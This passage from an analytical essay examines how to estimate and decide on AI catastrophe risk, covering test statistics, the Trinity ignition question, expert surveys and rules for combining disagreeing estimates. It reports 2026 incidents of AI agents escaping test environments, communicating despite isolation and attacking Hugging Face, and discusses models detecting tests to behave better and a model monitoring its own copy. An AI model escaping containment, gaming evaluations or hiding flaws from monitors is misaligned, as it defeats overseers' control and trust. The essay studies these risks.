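A developer that does not trust a long argument might try to test the model so thoroughly that it doesn't need one. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find a 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

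(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials. The true failure rate could be far lower, even zero, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

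The number of trials also depends on what counts as a trial. The developer's 0.01% is the chance that releasing the model causes a catastrophe within a year, so a direct test would need about 30,000 releases, each followed for a year. A developer could test single conversations instead, but that would take far more trials. If users hold a billion conversations in that year, the failure rate per conversation would have to be below about 10<sup>-13</sup>, and confirming it would take 30 trillion tests without a failure.

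Software engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement did not help either. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. They concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure reliability at this level.

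Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* after considering other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining them helps, but not enough. One reason is that testers find the frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs another long period without failures before trusting the repaired program.

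Neither paper claims that aircraft software is unsafe, since a program may meet a requirement even if nobody can show that it does. The requirements are also not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The assumptions behind these calculations are harder to satisfy for AI models. The trials must represent real use, but the public will use a model in ways its testers did not think of, and some people will search for inputs that make it fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) doubts that watching a model in a laboratory can give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. Häggström adds that users kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after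 release.

A low estimate based on test trials can be wrong if the failure rate changes after testing, which can happen whenever the developer gives the model new tools or attackers share a method that works. The estimate can also be wrong if the trials aren't independent. A thousand versions of one dangerous request may all test the same weakness, so the developer learns much less from them than from a thousand different requests.

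Unlike a flight-control program, a capable AI model might detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Häggström therefore calls it circular to rely on testing a model that could deceive its testers. Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30,000 of three million clean trials would then be informative, and the bound would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If the model detected every test, the trials would provide no bound on its behaviour in ordinary use.

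Developers' capability tests have the more practical aim of checking whether a model can carry out an essential step of a plan. If it cannot, it will not succeed however many people ask it to. But this conclusion depends on an argument that the step really is essential and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risk methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries assume that engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, which they cannot yet do for the most advanced AI.

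### The Trinity test

The fear that the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere dates from 1942. At a meeting that year, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that kept spreading. According to Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, his colleague Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and another physicist at the meeting recalled that the question lasted a few hours.

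Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote the report that Häggström quotes. They compared the energy a burning region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. They concluded that the losses always exceed the gains, so a chain reaction is unlikely to start at any temperature, according to their summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even when they assumed that the reaction was much easier to start than anyone thought likely, they found that it would die out. But they acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way.

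The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, dates this report to 14 August 1946, almost thirteen months after the Trinity test. Writers often get the date wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), for example, places it about six months before the test. Wellerstein has seen references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but not the report itself, and he does not know whether the physicists used exactly the same reasoning before Trinity.

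The date matters because Häggström cites the report's call for further work as evidence that the test went ahead on an inconclusive argument, and nobody could have read that call in July 1945. The call may also have been more about future weapons, since by 1946 Teller was interested in much more powerful hydrogen bombs. Teller's October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi supports Häggström better. In it, Teller says the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists' conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Nuclear Secrecy cautions that Teller had a reason to stress the earlier uncertainty, since it made his assurances about the hydrogen bomb sound firmer.

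*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, presents the same history as a model of good practice because the physicists took an alarming hypothesis seriously and studied it until the evidence was strong enough for the decision. Bethe later rejected a story that the project had accepted a three-in-a-million risk, and insisted that ignition was impossible. In 1979, calculations by scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory supported him, showing that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

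The commentary rightly credits the physicists with doing more than hoping for the best, but too little evidence survives from before July 1945 to show whether they had checked their answer well enough by the time of the test. The physicist Percy Bridgman made a more general objection in 1946, before nuclear tests at sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in conditions so new.

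The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere had advantages that AI developers lack. They were worried about one mechanism, which depended on well-understood forces, and they could compare the energy gained with the energy lost. No similar calculation shows whether a model's safeguards will hold. Even in nuclear physics, a single wrong assumption could survive expert review when the stakes were high. At the Castle Bravo test in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert. The conclusion about the atmosphere was still correct, but fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

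### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, events outside the laboratory tested some developers' judgments. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, which summarises a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed cases of advanced models leaving their test environments and gaining unauthorised internet access.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. It had therefore misjudged both how well it had contained the agents and how quickly it would notice a failure.

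The break-in also shows how assuming independence can make an estimate too low. A calculation that treated the 1,200 agents as independent trials would have given almost no chance of hundreds misbehaving together. But when agents can communicate or share the same underlying model, one agent's failure makes others more likely to fail.

A single breach can greatly change an estimate of how often containment fails. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that breaches occur in 1 of every 1,000 evaluations and a 10% chance that they occur in 1 of every 20. If one breach then occurs in the first 20 evaluations, she should raise the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 68%. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the evaluations are independent.) She should also become less confident in whatever argument led her to expect the lower rate. Ord and colleagues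 recommend using smaller accidents to test a method of estimating catastrophic risk, if the method also predicts how often those accidents happen.

But her probability of catastrophe should not rise by the same factor. A breach leads to mass deaths only if the model can also do enormous damage, does so, and nobody stops it in time. The incidents are good evidence about the chance of a breach, but much weaker evidence about these other conditions. METR judged that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, which is worrying but far less serious than trying to kill people.

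The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Digi24 reports that the disclosed incidents have caused no large-scale damage so far. Even if developers had made 100 comparable releases without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of only 3% per release, three hundred times the developer's estimate in the running example. The releases are also not really comparable, because newer models can do more, so a good record with weaker models may be little evidence about the next one. For human extinction, people could only ever observe a clean record, because no one would be left to observe any other.

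### The developer's interest in a low number

The errors discussed so far could happen to an impartial analyst. A developer, however, earns money and keeps up with its competitors by releasing models, so it has an interest in a low estimate. That interest can bias the estimate even if everyone is honest. If the safety team rechecks every alarming finding but accepts reassuring ones, it will catch more of the errors that overstate the risk than of those that understate it. Suppose 10% of its analyses initially overstate the risk and another 10% understate it, and the team catches and corrects 80% of the overstatements but only 20% of the understatements. Then 2% of the finished analyses overstate the risk and 8% understate it.

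Ord and his co-authors call this expectation bias, and they think it affects critics as well as advocates. People who warn about AI can also have interests of their own. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) wonders whether some prominent, well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse hope to build something like the military-industrial complex, with its job security. He says his own case for independent evaluation is also partly financial, since he wants governments, universities and auditors to offer stable jobs to people who do that work.

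Developers know more about their models than almost anyone else, and their estimate can be right even if they have a motive to keep it low. But the motive is a reason to give their unsupported judgment less weight and to ask who has checked it. Häggström goes further and argues that developers must show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. This seems fair when a company wants to expose other people to a danger it created, but the critics' reasoning needs to be examined just as carefully.

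### How a developer can answer

A developer can make its estimate more reliable by choosing conservative assumptions, as the physicists did when they exaggerated the danger from nitrogen. If the risk remains low when every uncertain number takes its worst plausible value, an error in one of those numbers matters less. But pessimistic values do not help if the model leaves something out. A developer could assume ten times as many attackers as it expects and still miss a kind of attack that nobody has considered.

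An estimate can be too low because it assumes that safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a million attempts. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common weakness that defeats all three, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it. Butler and Finelli found that engineers working on aircraft software cannot assume that separately written versions of a program will fail independently, and cannot confirm it by experiment at very low failure rates. An AI developer that uses a model to monitor another copy of itself should expect some shared weaknesses.

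A low estimate is more reliable when it rests on several arguments, each covering cases in which the earlier ones fail. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge as a dangerous one must, and that dangerous black holes, if they existed, would already have destroyed stars. An AI developer might similarly argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability and that its safeguards would hold even if the model had it. Together, these arguments are much stronger than two that rely on the same tests.

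Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilistic assessment with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Today's AI models are too poorly understood for such guarantees, so the researchers want research into systems that engineers can prove are safe.

Outside review addresses the developer's bias most directly. Ord and colleagues suggest that a blue team estimate the risk objectively while a red team tries to demonstrate a danger, and that each team then criticise the other's work. Touzet and her co-authors describe a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the result and regulators compare it with limits set beforehand. Reviewers need enough access to find mistakes and enough independence to report them. They should also use different methods, because people who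 share an assumption can repeat each other's errors, as biologists did for more than thirty years when they counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46.

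## Deciding when the estimates disagree

Reviewers who check a developer's work may reach different estimates. In the running example, the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, while two outside experts put it at 1% and 20%. A gap that wide is realistic, since published estimates of AI catastrophe differ by even more, although this is partly because people are answering different questions.

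### How far apart the estimates are

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's answers and reasons between rounds and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

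These figures are less alarming than they look, because an outcome could count as catastrophic for its financial or political damage even if nobody died. Environmental harm and inequality are two of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Some of the experts had also nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may worry more than experts in general.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, about a much worse outcome. One question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and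 the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%, so half of the answers fall outside even that very wide range.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Its researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question in an earlier round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes doubts about the method to misunderstandings, and partly to its own terse description of the survey. Wording does affect the answers. In the newest round, respondents' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098. The two events sound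 almost the same, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

Who answers also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used a slightly altered version of the same question. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their median estimate of the risk before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

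The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years as a direct result of AI. The panel gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a related project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which the forecasters are AI systems.

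| Who gave the estimate | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable damage, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
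| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, slow progress | Deaths of more than 10% of people | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| The same experts, rapid progress | Deaths of more than 10% of people | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
| AI forecasters that Harford describes | About a billion deaths | By 2030 and 2050 | Under 0.5% and under 5% |

The first and third rows use different definitions of catastrophe, so one group's 21.5% by 2030 and another's 0.08% do not necessarily conflict. The third row covers the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. That is about 800 times the death toll in the first row, which also counts financial losses. The institute's panel shows how much the definition matters. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of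 damage, but only 1% to 5% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same date.

People also disagree when they answer the same question. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded participants for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3% and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

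Rosenberg and colleagues then tried to find out why in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They brought together 22 people from the two camps for a longer exchange. The worried camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Each side came to understand the other's arguments, but neither moved far. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best candidates would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The two camps agreed much more about the next thousand years, for which the worried camp gave a 40% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI becomes dangerous, and evidence from the next few years may not resolve it.

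### Public statements in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The widely reported figure of more than 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, in a reply to Coxon (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Hubinger meant the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which is less than half as long.

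Both men were talking about AI in general. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger said that current models pose "low" risk and that he fears a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Either could accept the developer's 0.01% estimate for a single release, because their warnings concern the direction of the industry.

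Other researchers gave figures that are hard to compare. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano gave no number but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Yann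 LeCun at under 0.01%.

Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found the speakers through its own contacts. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. Another speaker, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

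Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once gave estimates of 10% to 25%. NDTV Profit reports that he now has doubts about "unconditional probabilities" because the outcome depends on what companies and governments choose to do. He thinks the risk could be very low if they act responsibly and much higher if they race.

An unconditional probability combines a view about the technology with a forecast of how people will behave. Suppose two analysts agree that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if companies race and 2% if they do not. The first expects a race with 50% probability, and the second with 20%. Their overall estimates are

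0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16% and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%.

They disagree only about politics. The conditional figures are the useful ones for a company deciding what to do, since it shouldn't treat its own behaviour as something to forecast. Amodei's point can also be inconvenient for developers, because a low overall estimate may depend on someone else's restraint. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity could die. Their low forecasts depend partly on those laws, so anyone who cites the forecasts as a reason not to pass them removes part of the forecasts' basis.

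### Whether to use the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, written in 2024 and reissued in 2026), they identify three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic.

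A forecaster could estimate the probability from past cases, as a car insurer does. The insurer counts accidents among a set of similar drivers, called a reference class, and its estimates might vary by 20% depending on which set it chooses. Human extinction through AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or keep control of it. The forecaster could instead deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this in part for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment. A good record on elections is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgment about AI, but nobody can check how well people forecast extinctions.

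Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models would harm some people, and it would owe them a better explanation than a risk estimate based on intuition.

The essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to using extinction as the standard. It cites a 2025 study by the research institute RAND that set aside nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The essay also points out that the most publicised incidents involved models being tested with deliberately relaxed limits, not commercial products with reasonable safeguards. This supports a lower estimate for a public release than the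 incidents might suggest. It is less reassuring about deployment inside a company, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at OpenAI.

A correct forecast may also fail to help. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think enough about what form the computers would take. Much of the demand went to laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a developer could estimate the probability of catastrophe correctly and still prepare for the wrong kind of catastrophe.

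Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that anyone who decides to release a model takes some view of how likely a catastrophe is, and that stating a figure lets other people criticise that view. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* accepts numbers if everyone understands them as degrees of confidence, not as odds like those of a lottery. Forecasters can also build a track record on smaller harms, such as AI accidents that kill 50 people or annual losses from cybercrime, and Harford thinks we may learn something from these about larger harms. Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general, and advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

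These replies are better reasons for writing down a probability than for relying on it. A forecaster's accuracy about cybercrime next year is only weak evidence that they will be accurate about the end of civilisation. The geologist, the insurer and the AI forecaster all give percentages, which makes it easy to forget how different their evidence is.

If the scepticism is right, it counts against low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who says that no method can support a 20% chance of extinction this century cannot claim to know that the chance is 0.01%. Showing that the high estimates have no basis removes one reason for thinking the danger is large, but does not establish that it is small.

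Some of this criticism may not apply to an estimate for a single release. If a developer shows that its model cannot carry out an essential step in making a biological weapon, it has a kind of deductive argument that century-long forecasts lack. For weaker models, the criticism therefore undermines a low estimate less than a high one. This advantage shrinks once a model can carry out the step, because the estimate then depends on what attackers do and how well safeguards work, and there is little past experience of either for new models.

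When neither side can support its estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on a government that wants to restrict people, while Häggström places it on a developer that wants to expose people to danger. Both positions follow from the plausible principle that whoever imposes a restriction or a risk on others must justify it, but they differ over which of the two to count. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. But releasing a system that could kill a million people is hardly a private decision, and those people can ask for a better justification than a guess, just as users of open models can.

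### Combining the three estimates

Suppose that the developer and the two experts still disagree after checking that they mean the same catastrophe and the same period. The obvious response is to combine their estimates, but there are several ways to do this, and they give very different answers in the running example.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Average | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.63% |

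For the last of these, each probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p). The method multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.0063, or about 0.63%

If the acceptable limit were 1%, the average of the estimates would exceed it, the median would equal it and the geometric mean would fall below it. If the limit were 0.1%, all three would exceed it, so only the developer's own estimate would be low enough to permit the release.

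Averaging the estimates is right for someone who thinks that one of the three people has the correct analysis and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. The chance of catastrophe is then the sum of one-third of each estimate, the same formula that Ord and colleagues use to allow for a flawed argument. The result depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the developer cut its estimate from 0.01% to zero, the average would fall by about 0.003 percentage points. If the second expert raised hers from 20% to 40%, the average would rise by about 6.7 percentage points, to 13.7%.

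The median suits cases where some estimates may be careless or dishonest, because nobody can move it far by exaggerating. But it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried person is, so the second expert could go from 20% to 90% without changing the result. The effect appears on a large scale in the AI Impacts survey, where the mean of 18.3% is nearly twice the median.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates. Suppose a test produces a result that is three times as likely if the release will end in catastrophe as if it will not. Everyone should then triple their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives about 1.9% in either order, while the average gives 15.3% if the three people update first and 18.4% if they combine first. It seems wrong that the order should matter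 when the evidence is the same.

The weakness of the geometric mean is that one extremely low estimate can drag it down. If the developer changed its estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, the average would still be 7.0%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.63% to about 0.014%, which is below the 0.1% limit. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other estimates. A developer that wants to release its model would therefore benefit from overconfidence. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify an estimate of one in a billion here, so the method is safe only after each person has adjusted their estimate for the chance that they are wrong.

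Each of these methods also assumes that every estimate deserves the same weight. If three members of the developer's safety team each submitted 0.01%, alongside the two outside experts, the median would drop from 1% to 0.01%. The team members share data and assumptions, so their agreement adds little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The answers are not independent, because the models learned from much the same text, very probably including what people have written about earlier surveys.

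Weighting the estimates by past accuracy would help, but no one has a suitable record. In the 2022 tournament, the experts knew more about AI but the superforecasters had better records on other subjects, so it was not obvious whose estimates should count for more. Saeri and colleagues chose experts because rating 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge, but they acknowledge that generalist forecasters might have given better-calibrated numbers.

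### How far to defer to others

An outsider, such as a regulator, should combine the estimates. The developer also has to decide whether the experts' views should change its own. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally likely to judge it correctly.

In a well-known example from David Christensen's 2007 article *Epistemology of Disagreement*, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45, and both have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, since the disagreement shows one of them has made a mistake and neither has a special reason to think it was the other. On this view, usually called conciliationism, a developer that regards the two experts as its peers should move its estimate substantially towards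 theirs.

Thomas Kelly disagrees, arguing that the original evidence still counts, so a person who reasoned correctly need not revise their estimate as far as one who made a mistake. If the developer's tests really do support 0.01%, two experts misreading them doesn't weaken that evidence. Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to apply because a developer that has made a mistake will also believe it reasoned correctly.

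The experts may not be the developer's peers. The developer has worked with its model for months, which may give it better judgment even if the experts have read the same reports. But it also makes money from a release, which could bias its estimate. Adam Elga, who defends giving a peer's view equal weight, argues that one should judge other people's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The developer may discount the second expert because her earlier forecasts were poor or because she misunderstood a test, but not just because she arrived at 20%, since it could then dismiss every critic for disagreeing.

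Elga recognises that this advice fails when people disagree about nearly everything related to the question. The two camps that Rosenberg and colleagues studied disagreed about how fast AI would improve, how well society would respond, and how much weight to give theoretical arguments. That leaves each camp with few undisputed facts for judging the other's reliability, so they can't settle who should defer without first settling much of what they disagree about.

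Non-experts have even less to go on. Hanania observes that they can usually trust a consensus, but that there is none here. If careful people with the same evidence arrive at 0.01% and 20%, the evidence probably does not determine a probability to within a factor of a thousand, and a combined figure such as 7.0% makes the group look far more certain than it is.

### When no single number is justified

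Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, calls the habit of treating unknown probabilities as known the "tuxedo syndrome". A gambler in a tuxedo at a roulette table can calculate the odds. An explorer in an unmapped jungle can't calculate the chance of meeting a tiger, and may meet unknown dangers. Decision theorists call the gambler's situation a decision under risk and the explorer's a decision under uncertainty. Hansson thinks that new technologies are usually more like the jungle, and that analysts who act as if they were in the casino give themselves and their clients an illusion of control.

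In the running example, this criticism applies to all three people, since none of their numbers comes from an observed frequency. It applies even more to someone who averages them and reports 7.0%, because the arithmetic adds a decimal place but no knowledge. Hansson still thinks analysts should work through the chains of events that could lead to an accident, because this is a good way to find weak points, even if the total probability deserves little trust.

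An alternative to a single number is an imprecise probability, a range or set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. In *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making*, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) explain why it might be needed, using the example of Julie, who is considering betting on tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects an even contest, but she knows nothing about either player in another. She might say 50% for both matches, but she has much better grounds for it in the first, and it seems reasonable for her to be more cautious about betting on the second.

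Under their rule, the decision-maker first discards every probability that is not reliable enough to take seriously. She then works out the expected value of each option under every remaining probability and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions will act as if following this kind of rule. The distinctive condition is a preference for hedging, meaning that if two uncertain options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

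To apply the rule to the running example, suppose that a release without a catastrophe is worth 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and withholding the model is worth 0. (These values are invented so that a release breaks even at about the 0.1% limit.) The expected value of a release is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

which comes to about 0.9 on the developer's estimate, −9 on the first expert's and −199 on the second's. The worst result for a release is −199 and the worst for withholding is 0, so the developer should withhold the model.

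The rule can favour a limited release over withholding the model. Suppose the developer could release the model to a small group of vetted users, which would be worth 0.3 units and carry a thousandth of the risk. On the second expert's estimate, the most pessimistic one, the chance of catastrophe would then be 0.02% and the expected value about 0.1, which is still better than withholding the model. A developer that follows the rule therefore has a reason to look for options like this one, which everyone in the dispute can accept.

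Critics object that the rule gives the most pessimistic expert a veto. If a hundred experts agreed with the developer and one said 20%, the worst result would still be −199. The size of the majority would not matter, and anyone could block a release by giving a high enough estimate. With these values, the first expert's 1% would block the release even without the second's estimate, because a release passes only when every estimate is below about 0.1%.

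One possible compromise is to give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. That would hardly help in this example because the possible loss is so large. The developer could release the model only by giving the worst case less than about 0.45% of the weight and the best case the rest.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin have a better answer in the first step of their rule, which removes unreliable probabilities before anyone looks for the worst case. The second expert's estimate counts only if she can explain how the catastrophe would happen and why the safeguards would not stop it. Someone must then decide which estimates are reliable enough. If the developer decides, it can discard the critics' estimates and keep its own, so the power of veto passes to the most optimistic person. The problem is worse when several companies can act separately, because the most optimistic developer will act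 first.

The rule's result can also change if withholding the model has dangers of its own. Amodei says that if responsible companies go too slowly, the wrong people will be in charge of the technology. A developer that takes this seriously has to work out the worst case for withholding too, and if that came to −300, the rule would favor release. The decision would then depend on which side could describe the more frightening possibility, so a developer's fears about its rivals need the same scrutiny as an expert's fears about the model.

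The range of estimates can also show how much more evidence the parties need. To bring the first expert from 1% down to 0.1%, the developer would have to produce evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear if the release is safe as if it will end in catastrophe. To bring the second expert down to 0.1%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely. A few more clean tests might satisfy the first expert, but the second will probably need a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe.

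### Precaution without probabilities

Under a precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In its crudest form the principle is useless, because it rules out almost every action, and inaction too. Hansson's example of excessive caution is a warning, printed in the journal *Nature* in 1969, that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might spread until it replaced all natural water and ended life on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but scientists might never have found this out if they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments.

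The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It applies the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under conditions set by John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster cannot trigger the principle.

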